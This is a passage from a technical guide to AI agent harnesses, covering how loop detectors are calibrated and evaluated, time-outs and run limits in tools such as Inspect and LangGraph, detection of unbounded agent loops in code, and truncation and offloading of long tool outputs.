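A developer can replace guesses with measurements by *calibrating* the detector on labelled trajectories. The harness first records a set of runs with the detector in logging mode, so that no alarm changes what the agent does. People then read the trajectories without seeing the alarms and mark the call at which the agent stopped making progress, if there is one. Finally, the developer replays the detector over the same trajectories at each possible threshold and computes three numbers:

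- **Precision**: the share of alarms that are right.
- **Recall**: the share of stuck runs that the detector flags.
- **Delay**: the number of calls between the start of the loop and the alarm.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and makes recall and delay worse.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) detects word-for-word repetition by checking whether a passage of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of an output. Measured against blind human labels for 81 outputs, the detector had a precision of 0.878 and a recall of 0.818, so people and the rule disagreed fairly often even on exact repetition. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) tries to predict text loops before they begin, so it measures lead time rather than delay. Lead time is the number of tokens between the alert and the start of the loop.

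Loops may be rare, so a random sample of runs can contain very few. In the invented example, 80 random runs would include about four stuck ones. Developers can label extra stuck runs to estimate recall better, but then they have to correct the precision. At a threshold of three, a sample of 50 stuck and 50 healthy runs would produce 50 correct detections and about four false alarms, for an apparent precision of 50/54, or 93%. In actual use, precision would be 40%, because healthy runs are 19 times as common as stuck ones.

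Measuring the false-alarm rate takes many healthy runs. If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 healthy runs, its true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean about 28 false alarms among the 950 healthy runs in the example.

### Why settings may not transfer between models

Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that are stuck, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of healthy runs that the detector flags. Then

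$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the invented example, $\pi$ is 5%, $r$ is 1, and $f$ is 8% at three identical calls or 2% at five. If a better model gets stuck in only 0.5% of its runs but repeats calls for good reasons just as often, the same detector's precision drops from 40% to 6% at three calls and from 72% to 20% at five, so most alarms are false at either threshold.

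OpenClaw recommends turning on the main detector for smaller models and says that flagship models rarely need it. For users who get false alarms, it suggests higher thresholds or a shorter history. Shortening the history needs some care, because a detector that keeps only the last 15 calls presumably can't reach a threshold of 20.

*DeLoop* compared Qwen3-8B before and after training it to avoid loops. The share of its repeated calls that were loops fell from about 70% to 30%, and the rest returned something new. A rule that flags every repeated call as a loop would therefore have been mostly right before training and mostly wrong afterward, even though the model was nearly the same.

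In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) used one set of loop-detection rules on four open models without retuning them, and all four solved more coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the rules were part of a package that also shortened old tool results in a very small context window, so the improvement doesn't show that the thresholds suited each model.

### Responses, from mildest to most severe

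The harness can log the alarm and let the agent carry on. This can't help a stuck run, but it provides the data for calibration. OpenRouter lets the developer's code inspect each alarm and change the response, for instance from blocking to logging for a tool that is often called repeatedly without harm.

When the harness detects a loop, it can remind the model by adding a message about the repetition to the history. Fan and colleagues send one reminder per streak, with different wording for calls that keep failing and calls that merely repeat. For failing calls, they tell the model to read the error and then try a different command, look at more context or reconsider its plan.

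A reminder that includes advice isn't always better than a plain one. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) compared plain reminders with reminders that also suggested a direction. For a problem the paper calls "strategic fixation", agents made a substantive correction after 118 of 169 plain reminders (70%) and 96 of 162 guided ones (59%). The difference is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, and a correction doesn't mean the agent solved the task, but the results show no sign that the extra guidance helped.

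*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses genetic data in 16 steps, using an open model with 30 billion parameters. When the model repeats an identical tool call, the harness sends a reminder to stop using tools and summarise the step. The harness sent this reminder 14 times in six sessions. The loop stopped in 12 cases, and in the other two the model continued until it reached the limit of 200 calls.

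The loop stopped after a reminder in 12 of 14 cases (86%), but the step succeeded in only 8 of those 12. The 4 failures included all three cases from a step that assembles genetic sequences. The reminder was easy to follow because the model only had to stop. An agent halfway through fixing a bug has to find something better to do, which is harder. With 14 cases, the true stopping rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%, and the range should be wider because several cases came from the same session. There was also no comparison group of similar loops without a reminder.

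The RADAgent team ran a controlled test with simulated models. A "responsive" program repeated a call until it received a reminder, and a "resistant" one ignored all reminders. Without reminders, the responsive program ran to the limit, and with at least one it stopped at turn 4. The resistant program always ran to the limit. The test confirms that the harness delivers the reminder and that the limit stops a program that ignores it. It doesn't measure how often a real model would respond, because the programmers decided in advance how the simulated models would behave.

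OpenRouter can run the next turn on a more capable model and then switch back. The developer can limit how often it switches in a conversation, so that a model that loops a lot doesn't run up a large bill.

The harness can **block the repeated call** and return an error that explains why. This prevents harmful side effects, such as a second payment, but the model still has to produce something else. OpenRouter warns developers who turn on blocking without a rule for ending the run, because the model could keep sending the blocked call indefinitely.

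*CANDID* restricts the model's options further. Its judge lists actions to avoid and suggests a direction for getting out of the loop. The harness also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished during recovery, presumably because a model that has just been told it is stuck may end the task early.

**Asking a person.** If the agent repeats itself again after a warning, OpenDev pauses the run and consults the user. A person can supply a missing password or notice that the task is impossible. Nobody answers in an unattended run, so the harness needs a fallback.

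**Restarting from an earlier state.** The harness can go back to a point before the loop or to the beginning. A proper *rollback* restores the files as well as the history, since otherwise the model will find edits it has no record of making. A rollback can't undo actions outside the agent's workspace, such as sending a message. The designer also has to decide whether the harness tells the model about the failed attempt. If it doesn't, the model has no reason to act differently the second time.

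**Ending the run** has the most predictable effect on cost and the worst consequences if the alarm is false. The harness should record the reason, as Fan and colleagues' does, so that a reader can tell whether the detector ended the run or the agent finished. OpenRouter also closes any unfinished tool calls with an error message, which keeps the conversation valid so a user can resume it later.

### Controlled tests

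*DeLoop* compared several of these responses on the same 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks each take many tool calls. The agent used Qwen3-8B, and the harness summarised the agent's history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens.

| Response | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
| Model criticises its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
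| Blocked repeats | 46.7% (including blocked calls) | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Ended run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |

None of the responses clearly raised the number of solved tasks. Ending stuck runs saved 13% of the steps but lost about ten tasks, a loss that the invented example predicts for a detector with false alarms. The other differences were four tasks or fewer and could easily be noise.

Blocking repeated calls cut the share of runs with a loop to 5.7%, counting only calls that the harness ran. But the model still issued repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. It also used slightly more tokens, because it wrote out each call that the harness then refused.

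*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, and also found that preventing repetition doesn't solve the task. Banning the failed call did not change task success. Telling the model not to repeat the call raised success by 17 percentage points (uncertainty range 4 to 33), but did little to reduce repetition.

In the same experiments, 29% of runs with the standard harness ended in a loop. A clean restart raised that to 67%, the worst result of any option. Removing the exact text of the failed call from the context reduced the rate to 8%, and adding a ban reduced it to 4%.

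*DeLoop* offers a likely explanation for the restarts. It reports that Qwen3-8B immediately repeated its latest call in 48.8% of samples when the record of that call was deleted from its history, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. A model that restarts loses the evidence that its first idea failed. It may be best to record that the attempt failed but omit the wording of the call, which the model might otherwise copy. Neither paper tested a rollback that restores the files and leaves a note about the failed attempt.

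There is better evidence for getting help from a stronger model. *Stop Going in Circles* let a large language model take over from Jev for at most two actions whenever Jev repeated itself. This solved 25 percentage points more tasks in MapReader, and 11 more in TextWorld, another set of text games, than takeovers at random moments with a closely matched number of large-model actions. In a third environment, ALFWorld, the differences were smaller and the amounts of help were less closely matched. The gains in MapReader and TextWorld show that a loop is a good moment to intervene, provided the response adds an ability the agent lacked.

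There is less evidence for coding agents with larger models. Fan and colleagues kept their detector on in every experiment, so their study can't show its effect. Lewis warns that a reminder can interrupt useful repetition and calls for a separate test in which only the detector's response varies. In one existing comparison, with a context window of 262,144 tokens that the agent almost never filled, the harness with the full package, including the detector, solved 101 of 169 tasks, and the plain harness solved 102. The detector probably made little difference there, unless it helped some runs and harmed about as many others.

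Developers who can train the model can also use *DeLoop*'s main method, which collects cases where the agent repeated a call and later did something different. It then trains the model to prefer the later action to the repeated one, given the same history. This needs no human labels. On Qwen3-8B, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the number of steps per task from 15.00 to 4.67, while the share of solved tasks barely changed. None of the responses in the table came close to these reductions. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the share of solved tasks rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, which suggests that a more capable model can make better use of the steps it saves.

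## Time-outs for hung commands and limits on whole runs

Loop detectors compare tool calls, so they can't help when a call never ends, like the command that started the web server in the date-bug run. Only a time-out can end such a call. The harness also needs a limit on the whole run to stop agents that keep trying new calls without making progress.

### Why a command never returns

Some programs, such as web servers, run until somebody stops them. Others wait for keystrokes, such as the text editor `vim` and the pager `less`, which shows a long file one screen at a time. A login command may wait for a password. An agent can open a pager by accident, because `git log` and similar commands often start one when they run in a terminal.

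Anthropic's developer guide *Bash tool* shows how a command that waits for input can block a harness. The example harness keeps one shell open and follows each command with a second one that prints a unique marker line. It treats the output as complete when the marker appears. If the first command is waiting for input, the shell never reaches the second, so the marker never appears. The waiting program may even read the marker command as its input.

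### Fixed and no-change time-outs

A *fixed time-out* fires a set time after the command starts. A *no-change time-out* fires when the command has printed nothing new for a set time. If the command started at $t_0$ and last printed something at $t_{\text{out}}$, the two rules fire when

$$t - t_0 > T \qquad \text{and} \qquad t - t_{\text{out}} > Q$$

Anthropic's example uses a fixed time-out of $T$ = 30 seconds. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers something close to both rules. Its `bash` tool accepts a fixed time-out but has none by default, according to AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, so a hung command runs until some other limit ends it. The examples in AISI's *Standard Tools* set the time-out to 180 seconds. The separate `bash_session` tool keeps a shell open between calls, waits up to 30 seconds for output by default, and returns an empty string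 if none comes.

OpenHands sets the `no_change_timeout_seconds` option to 3 seconds in its example of an agent working in Python's interactive mode. This suits a prompt that responds immediately, but a build would trigger the time-out at every short pause.

The table applies both rules to four invented commands.

| Command | Fixed, 180 seconds | No change for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | Fires at 3:00 | Fires at 0:30 |
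| Web server that logs a line every 10 seconds | Fires at 3:00 | Never fires |
| Tests that run silently for 2 minutes | Doesn't fire | Fires at 0:30 |
| Build that prints for 8 minutes, then is silent for 4 | Fires at 3:00 | Fires at 8:30 |

Both rules cut off the healthy build as if it had stalled. To let it finish, the fixed time-out would have to exceed 12 minutes and the no-change time-out 4 minutes, and the agent would then wait that long at every password prompt. The no-change rule works better for programs that print often, but it needs a fixed time-out as a backup because the web server keeps printing and so never triggers it.

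Full builds of very large projects take more than 30 minutes, according to GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*, a guide to running agents in GitHub's automation service. Its example for a C++ project gives the agent 30 minutes in total and 5 minutes per tool call. With these limits, a six-minute build can never finish in an ordinary call, and each attempt uses up five of the 30 minutes.

### Kill it, keep it or answer it

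The simplest response to a hung command is to kill it. Anthropic's example kills the shell and every process the command started, opens a new shell and returns an error to the model. Killing only the shell could leave a server running and its network port in use. The restart keeps the agent's files, but it resets the working directory and environment variables and ends any background processes.

In that example the model also doesn't receive the command's output. The error message shows that the command did not finish within 30 seconds, but not that the last line was "Password:". Including the last few lines of output in the error would add little text and would often explain why the command stalled.

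The harness can instead leave the process running and return control to the agent. OpenHands returns the output so far, and the agent can then send input to the same program. Inspect's `bash_session` also lets the model answer a password prompt. If the time-out expires while a command is still working properly, the agent uses one extra turn but doesn't lose a whole build, so a much shorter time-out is acceptable.

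In a run recorded in one of Google's code repositories, the prompt lets the model choose how many seconds to wait after its keystrokes, up to 60 at a time. The model may send empty keystrokes to wait again. The 12-minute build would take at least 12 waits, and a loop detector that ignores results would flag them.

The agent can run slow commands in the background, write their output to a log file and check the file later. Inspect's `bash` tool has a `background` option for this, but it only adds advice to the tool's description. If the model runs a slow command normally anyway, the time-out still applies.

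A harness has to report its own actions correctly. ConnectOnion (2026), the maker of an agent framework, describes an agent that asked to run a shell command for two hours. The framework silently reduced every time-out above 600 seconds to 600, so the command stopped after ten minutes. The tool returned the error as ordinary text, the framework logged the call as a success, and the agent treated the command as completed. The ten-minute cap had been reasonable for commands typed at a terminal, but agents had begun using the same tool to launch other agents, which can easily need longer.

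### What a run limit counts

A time-out covers only one call, so an agent that makes a thousand quick, varied and useless calls will never trigger it, and may not trigger a loop detector either. A limit on the whole run will eventually stop such an agent.

AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six limits that an evaluator can set for each *sample*, Inspect's word for one attempt at one task.

| Limit | What it counts |
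|---|---|
| Time | Seconds on the clock |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting, for example for a busy model provider or a person's approval |
| Messages | Every message in the conversation, including the task and all observations |
| Turns | Calls to the model, with a retried call counted once |
| Tokens | By default, all tokens that the model reads or writes |
| Cost | Dollars, computed from token use and a price list that the evaluator supplies |

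These units can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose a run is limited to 30 messages, and the first two are the standing instructions and the task. An agent that makes one tool call per turn adds two messages each turn and gets 14 turns. An agent that makes three calls per turn adds four messages each turn and gets only 7 turns, although it makes more calls in total (21 against 14).

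The earlier example run starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 500 per turn, 200 of them from the model. A limit of 500,000 tokens ends it at turn 36, because every turn counts the whole history again. Inspect can also count only the model's output, and the same limit would then allow 2,500 turns, more than would fit into a million-token window. With a formula that counts input tokens at a tenth, roughly in line with the usual price of cached tokens, the run ends at turn 129. A reported limit of 500,000 tokens is therefore nearly useless unless the report specifies how tokens were counted.

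According to AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, reaching the time limit cancels whatever is running, so this limit can end a stall. Inspect checks the other limits only at particular moments, such as when it calls the model, so it can't check them while a command hangs. An evaluator who leaves `bash` without a time-out and sets only a working-time limit could wait indefinitely. AISI recommends always setting a time limit as well, since working time can undercount.

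LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs, limits a run by counting *super-steps*. Each node in the graph is a piece of code, such as a model call or a round of tool calls. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, and nodes that run one after another use separate ones. LangChain's *Graph API* gives the default limit as 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4. In a simple agent that alternates between the model and its tools, this allows about 5,000 model calls, so a runaway program will run up a very large bill before the limit stops it.

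The unit confuses developers. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls could stay under a limit of 50. Another user explained that all the tool calls in one reply share a super-step, so the run had used only about 34. Extra code can also use up super-steps. With a limit of 50, a plain agent gets 25 model calls, but adding one hook before each model call and another at the start of the run reduces this to 16.

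LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says that a run usually hits the limit because of an infinite loop, though a complex graph can reach it naturally. For such graphs, it suggests passing a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example, but that is 90% below the current default.

### What happens to unfinished work

When a run exceeds LangGraph's limit, the library raises a `GraphRecursionError`. As nirgi noticed, the caller then gets an error instead of the agent's partial answer. The developer can recover the work only if the program streamed the state after every super-step or saved checkpoints. With a checkpoint, the run can also resume under a higher limit. Another option, suggested in the same thread, is a separate cap on model or tool calls that ends the run normally before the exception occurs.

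When a run reaches a limit, Inspect ends the sample and scores its current state. AISI expects the result to be "nearly always" incorrect, but this depends on what the scorer checks. Suppose the date-bug agent reaches its turn limit just after the editor applies the right fix, but before the agent writes a final message. A scorer that runs the tests on the agent's files will mark the task solved, while one that looks for a final answer will mark it failed.

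By contrast, Inspect does not score samples that fail with an error, as AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an older version of the guide, explains. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 and reaches a limit on 10. If those 10 count as failures, its score is 60%. If the harness instead raises an ordinary error at the limit and the evaluation drops those samples, the same work scores 60/90, or 67%.

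What happens when an agent reaches its limit in Inspect also depends on how the evaluator's code starts the agent. If the agent is the main solver, its limit ends the sample. If it is a tool for another agent, the other agent gets a message about the limit and carries on. If the code calls the agent directly through `run()`, the code gets back the conversation so far and the limit error, and could then ask the model for a final answer based on the partial work. Until recently, some agents that ran inside a sandbox did not follow these rules. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an October 31 fix for agent limits that had ended the whole sample instead of just the agent.

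OpenHands stops when the agent finishes or reaches its maximum number of iterations. It lists finished, error and stuck as the statuses for a completed run. None is specific to the iteration limit, so an evaluator needs more than the status to count the runs ended by safeguards.

A harness can also warn the agent before it reaches a limit. Inspect lets code query how much of each limit remains, so the harness could tell the model that it has five turns left and should submit its best answer. The warning helps only if the limit is large enough for useful work, and AISI has found that evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what newer models can do.

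### Finding code without an effective limit

A limit protects a run from a loop only if it counts what the loop repeats. LangGraph's recursion limit counts super-steps, and a loop inside a single node takes place within one super-step. If that loop calls the model until it returns valid output, the recursion limit never ends it.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool called IAL-Scan that searches for such mistakes. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a path in the code that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agent steps with no effective bound. The tool analyses Python code without running it, in four steps:

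1. It translates the code into a common list of facts: loops, model and tool calls, updates to stored data, exits and limits. Built-in descriptions of eight frameworks add connections that the code leaves implicit, such as a LangGraph edge from one node to another.
2. It builds a dependence graph. The nodes are loops and other controllers, costly calls, growing data and the functions or agents that contain them. The edges show how execution can pass from one to another.
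3. It searches the graph for *strongly connected components*, groups of nodes in which each node can be reached from every other. Any repeated path lies inside such a group. The tool keeps those that an agent can enter and that repeat agent steps, make costly calls or add to stored data.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the repeated path itself. A cap on an inner agent's turns, for example, doesn't bound an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

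GPT-5.5 then reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that look harmless.

The main example comes from the open-source project Bisheng, where a function calls a model in a `while` loop that continues as long as the model keeps asking for tools. When the model requests a web search, the function adds the request and its result to the history and calls the model again. The loop's exit depends on the model's output, so IAL-Scan does not count it as a bound. The loop is also inside the wrapper for a single model call, so a turn limit on the surrounding agent would probably count the whole loop as one turn.

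Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 repositories with IAL-Scan, which found 340 possible unbounded loops in 264 projects and reported 74 after a review by GPT-5.5. Two of the researchers read each case and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls without a cap (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The researchers confirmed the cases by reading the code, which shows that the loops have no limit but not how often real runs get stuck in them.

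Of the 74 cases the tool flagged, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. The other six were false alarms because the code had an effective limit that was hard to detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

Precision doesn't account for real cases that the tool missed. Hou and colleagues looked for missed cases by running two other methods, a coding agent and direct prompting of GPT-5.5, and reviewing 239 places that only those methods had flagged. They found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. If there were no others, its recall would be 68/75, or 91%.

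There are probably other failures. The search covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285. The coding agent also hit a time or error limit in 75 of the 264, and the direct prompts covered only 12,958 of 34,634 Python files. Hou and colleagues' comparison of the three methods lists no misses for IAL-Scan because it counts only the 68 failures that IAL-Scan found. The figure of 47 out of 6,549 projects is therefore a minimum, not an estimate of how common the problem is.

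The number of confirmed cases also varies between runs of the tool. In three runs on the 264 projects, the code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but GPT-5.5 kept all 68 confirmed failures in the first run, 64 in the second and 60 in the third. A developer who scans a project once may therefore miss a loop that a second scan would report.

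## Shortening a single overlong output

A command can finish in a second and still print 400,000 characters, like the one that printed the server log in the date-bug run. Time-outs and run limits don't prevent this, so the harness has to shorten the output before adding it to the history. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits*, a guide to a Python harness for building agents, recommends doing this once, when the output arrives. The earlier history then stays unchanged, so its cached tokens remain usable.

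### Measuring and cutting

The harness measures the output and compares it with a cap. If the output is too long, the harness keeps the beginning (the head), the end (the tail) or both, and inserts a marker where text is missing. Suppose the output has $n$ characters and the harness keeps $h$ from the head and $t$ from the tail. With a marker of $m$ characters and a cap of $L$,

$$h + t + m \le L$$

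and the character at position $p$ survives only if $p \le h$ or $p > n - t$.

The unit used for a cap affects how much text it allows. In English text a character usually takes one byte, but most Chinese characters take three in the common UTF-8 encoding, so a cap of 16,384 bytes allows only about 5,500 of them. A cap on lines fails on files with all their data on one line, so zeptoclaw, a small assistant agent, limits output to 2,000 lines and also to 50,000 bytes. Counting tokens exactly requires the model's own tokeniser. Pydantic's harness can compare an estimated token count with the threshold, but it still makes the cut in characters.

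Some tools can limit the number of results instead. In a course on building agents, the web-hosting company Vercel limits a search tool to 50 matches and includes the total number in the output, so the model can narrow the search if needed.

Pydantic suggests keeping the head of a file, where headers and definitions are, and the tail of build and test output, where errors usually appear. The default is to keep both ends. The harness's shell tool puts the exit code at the end of a command's output, so keeping just the head can remove the only line that shows whether the command succeeded. A developer can prevent this by reserving the last few lines, as long as they fit under the cap.

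### Caps in current harnesses

The table compares five harnesses. The figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come from Anthropic's *Tools reference*, those for Inspect from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*, and those for Codex from OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. Kumar gives the default for SWE-agent. The token counts assume four characters per token.

| Harness | Cap on one output | Tokens, roughly | What the model gets above the cap |
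|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters | 25,000 | Part of the output |
| Codex | 12,000 tokens in the sample; otherwise depends on the model | 12,000 | Part of the output |
| Claude Code, successful command | About 30,000 characters | 7,500 | A short preview and the path of a saved file |
| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters | 2,500 | Both ends, with no file path |
| Inspect | 16,384 bytes | 4,100 | Part of the output |
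| Pydantic | 10,000 characters | 2,500 | A preview and a pointer to the saved text |

These limits change often. *Silent Tool Truncation* (2026), a blog post from May, gives a fixed Codex cap of 10 KiB or 256 lines, but OpenAI's sample now sets the limit in tokens. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a set of notes on the source code, lists a fallback of 10,000 bytes for models without their own limit. Until September 2026, one token setting covered every Codex tool. According to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026), users can now set separate limits for tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside services.

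A harness can also apply several caps in sequence. In Inspect, a command that prints more than 10 MiB gives the model an error instead of a shortened output, according to UK AISI's *Custom Tools*. Pydantic's shell tool applies its own cap before the general one. If the shell tool has already cut the output, the "full" text the harness saves afterwards is also incomplete.

Claude Code's `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH` setting controls how much the harness reads back from its working file. Raising it gives the harness more text to take a failed command's excerpt from, but the excerpt shown to the model stays at about 10,000 characters.

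The size that triggers truncation can be much larger than the size of the text that is kept. GitLab's *feat: add tool response truncation*, a proposed change to the company's agent software, cuts any output above 100 KiB down to 5 KiB. A 99 KiB output would reach the model whole and take up about 25,000 tokens, while a 101 KiB output would lose 95% of its text.

### An error in the middle of a log

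Suppose an agent runs some tests that produce a 30,000-character log, and its harness caps output at 10,000 characters. The error showing that the test database failed to start appears at character 12,000. The rest of the log is a long series of failures from tests that couldn't connect to the database.

Suppose a 30,000-character output has an error at character 12,000 and the cap is 10,000 characters. Keeping the head preserves characters 1 to 10,000, keeping the tail preserves 20,001 to 30,000, and keeping 5,000 from each end preserves 1 to 5,000 and 25,001 to 30,000. All three lose the error, and no other split between head and tail would keep it, because the head would have to reach character 12,000 or the tail would have to exceed 18,000 characters. With equal halves, the cap would have to be at least 24,000, even without counting the truncation marker.

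The tail could also mislead the model. It contains dozens of connection errors but not their cause, so the model might start rewriting connection code that already works.

The whole log would fit under the caps for SWE-agent and Codex in the table. In Claude Code, the result depends on the exit code. Test programs normally exit with code 1 when a test fails, and Claude Code treats that code as a failure except for a few commands, such as `grep` and `diff`. The model would therefore get about 10,000 characters from the start and end of the log, which probably wouldn't include the error. If the tests had passed, it could have received about 30,000 characters. An agent can avoid this problem by sending the test output to a file and searching it.

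### What a marker should contain

Since no fixed rule can keep the right part of every output, the marker has to help the model find what is missing. For the test log, a useful marker would be:

> [Characters 5,001–25,000 of 30,000 removed. To find the first error, rerun the tests and pipe the output into `grep -n -i -m 1 error`.]

Marking where text was removed matters as well as stating how much. Without a marker at the gap, character 5,000 is followed directly by character 25,001, and a model reading a source file could mistake the two parts for continuous code.

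*Silent Tool Truncation* gives an example of truncation without a marker. A tool returns 142 KB of JSON, and the harness drops everything after byte 8,192. The model confidently answers from about 6% of the data, and the log records a successful call. An engineer who later investigates the wrong answer may conclude that the model ignored evidence it never received.

Existing harnesses mark truncated output in different ways. In the Codex source code, *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)* adds the total number of lines above a shell command's output and a marker with the words "tokens truncated". Pydantic's marker contains an instruction to rerun the original tool for the full output. Taken literally, this is poor advice, because the same call would hit the same cap and return the same shortened text. The model has to request less output, such as a range of lines. Pydantic's harness also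 omits the marker if the cap is too small to fit the marker and some of the output, so a very low cap can remove text without any notice.

Saving the full output to a file lets the agent see what was cut without rerunning the command. Rerunning tests may take half an hour, and the failure may not happen the second time.

Claude Code also limits an ordinary file read to 25,000 tokens and returns only the first page of a longer file, with a "PARTIAL view" notice. Before an edit, the harness may check that the model has read the file, and a partial read doesn't count. This check protects newer models less because they can often edit without having read the file.

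### How agents respond to shortened outputs

Kumar measured how often this happens in 600 coding runs from a public collection, with 150 runs for each combination of two harnesses (OpenHands and SWE-agent) and two open models (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and MiniMax-M2.5).

Most observations were short. The median was between 118 and 286 tokens in the four groups, and the 90th percentile was between 749 and 1,258. The largest observation in each group had between 12,854 and 33,494 tokens. Kumar attributes the low medians to the design of the tools, which return one region of a file or the result of one test. Truncation doesn't explain the medians, since SWE-agent's cap is about a hundred times higher.

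The harnesses shortened only 518 of the 56,164 observations (0.92%), but most runs (367 of 600) had at least one shortened observation.

In 468 cases the marker included advice, such as narrowing the search with `grep -n`, and the agent's next action narrowed the query in 76.9% of them. After the 50 markers without advice, the next action narrowed the query in 44.0% of cases. No agent repeated the identical command after either kind of marker, and only one ended its run immediately after a marker with advice.

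The difference is large, but the advice may not fully explain it, because the markers were not assigned at random. The bare ones may have come from different tools or appeared where narrowing the query made less sense, perhaps because the visible part already contained what the agent needed. With only 50 bare markers, the true rate could be from about 31% to 58%, even if each case is independent. Kumar also did not measure whether agents found the missing text after narrowing the query. A proper test would cut the same outputs in the same way, vary only the marker, and compare how many tasks the agents solve.

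The collection also excludes any run that reached its iteration limit or that the harness ended early. These runs would be the most informative about failure, such as when an agent keeps rereading a huge log until it runs out of turns. Kumar warns that very long observations may be more common than these figures suggest, and that the leading proprietary models may behave differently.

Even so, adding a sentence of advice costs almost nothing, so a developer has little reason to wait for better evidence.

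### Turns and output size

Kumar also found, using a regression on logarithmic scales, that the number of turns explained 84% of the variance in a run's cost, while the mean size of an observation explained 4%. A run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much.

Part of this is arithmetic, as Kumar acknowledges. A run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns, so a run with more turns will almost always cost more. The result doesn't show that a developer could remove turns without the agent solving fewer tasks.

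The 4% also understates the role of output size, because the longest runs tended to have the smallest observations. Once the regression includes the number of turns, adding observation size explains another 10% of the variance.

Cutting an output can save tokens but add turns if the model has to search for the missing text. Suppose that in the earlier example run, which starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 500 in each of 100 turns, the harness cuts an output from 7,500 tokens to 2,500 after turn 10. If cached tokens are a tenth of the full price, the cut saves the equivalent of as much as 49,500 full-price tokens. An extra turn costs about 6,000, not counting the text the model writes, so the cut saves money unless it causes more than eight extra turns. The same cut after turn 95 saves only 7,000, most of which would be lost to one extra turn.

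A tighter cap would also remove text that the agent is more likely to need. Edits made up 30% of the turns in Kumar's data but 52% of the observation tokens, because the editor returns the surrounding code after each change. Observations from edits averaged 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reading files and running commands.

A harness can have a cheaper model summarise long outputs instead of cutting them. Kumar simulated both methods at five size thresholds in each of the four groups. Truncation cost the same or less every time, but the difference never exceeded 0.17 percentage points. A summary may still preserve more of what matters. In an earlier experiment that Kumar cites, agents solved 60% of tasks when a model condensed old material and 58% when the harness deleted observations, which is weak evidence for the extra model call.

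### When the model's own reply is cut off

Inspect's `max_tokens` setting caps the length of a model's reply, with a default that depends on the model. If the model reaches the limit while writing a tool call, the harness receives only the first part of the call.

Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens, or about 16,000 characters, and the model calls the editor to write a 20,000-character file. The reply ends about four-fifths of the way through the file. The arguments are JSON, so they lack the closing quotation mark and brace, and an ordinary parser rejects them. A harness that receives the reply piece by piece can't treat a parsing failure as a sign of truncation until the reply ends, because, as UK AISI notes, the arguments are incomplete JSON until the call finishes.

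The stop reason is a more reliable sign. Inspect records `tool_calls` when the model stops normally to use a tool, `max_tokens` when it reaches the generation limit, and `model_length` when it runs out of context window. The harness should check the stop reason before it runs any calls, because a truncated reply can still parse. Some software repairs broken JSON by adding the missing punctuation, which here would produce a valid call that overwrites the file with its first four-fifths. If a reply contains several calls, the limit may also fall between two of them, so that the second is missing but there is no syntax error.

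After a `max_tokens` stop, the harness can raise the limit and retry, or return an error message saying that the output was cut off and suggesting that the model write the file in parts. If the message mentions only invalid JSON, the model may look for a typo, send the same long call again and hit the same limit. The limit may also come from the connection to the provider rather than the evaluator's settings. UK AISI recently fixed a problem in Inspect that cut off some long replies from Google's Gemini models at a per-request cap. After a `model_length` stop, raising the generation limit has no effect, and the harness has to shorten the history before the model can finish the call.

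## Saving long outputs to files and clearing old ones

The history grows with each turn even if the harness truncates every output. A long run therefore needs to keep some information outside the context window, and current harnesses use three methods to do this, often together.

*Offloading* saves a long output to a file, which keeps the full text available, but the agent has to open the file to see it. *Elision*, sometimes called masking, replaces old observations with placeholders and leaves the agent's commands and reasoning in the prompt. *Summarising*, or compaction, has a model rewrite a stretch of the history as a short text, which replaces the original commands, reasoning and observations in the prompt.

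*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) defines elision with a window of $M$ turns. Each time the harness builds a prompt, it keeps the observations from the previous $M$ turns and replaces every older one with a placeholder. The earlier example run starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 200 from the model and 300 from a tool each turn. With $M = 10$ and placeholders of 20 tokens, its prompt at turn 100 has 29,580 tokens instead of 54,500. The prompt still grows because the model's own text stays in the history.

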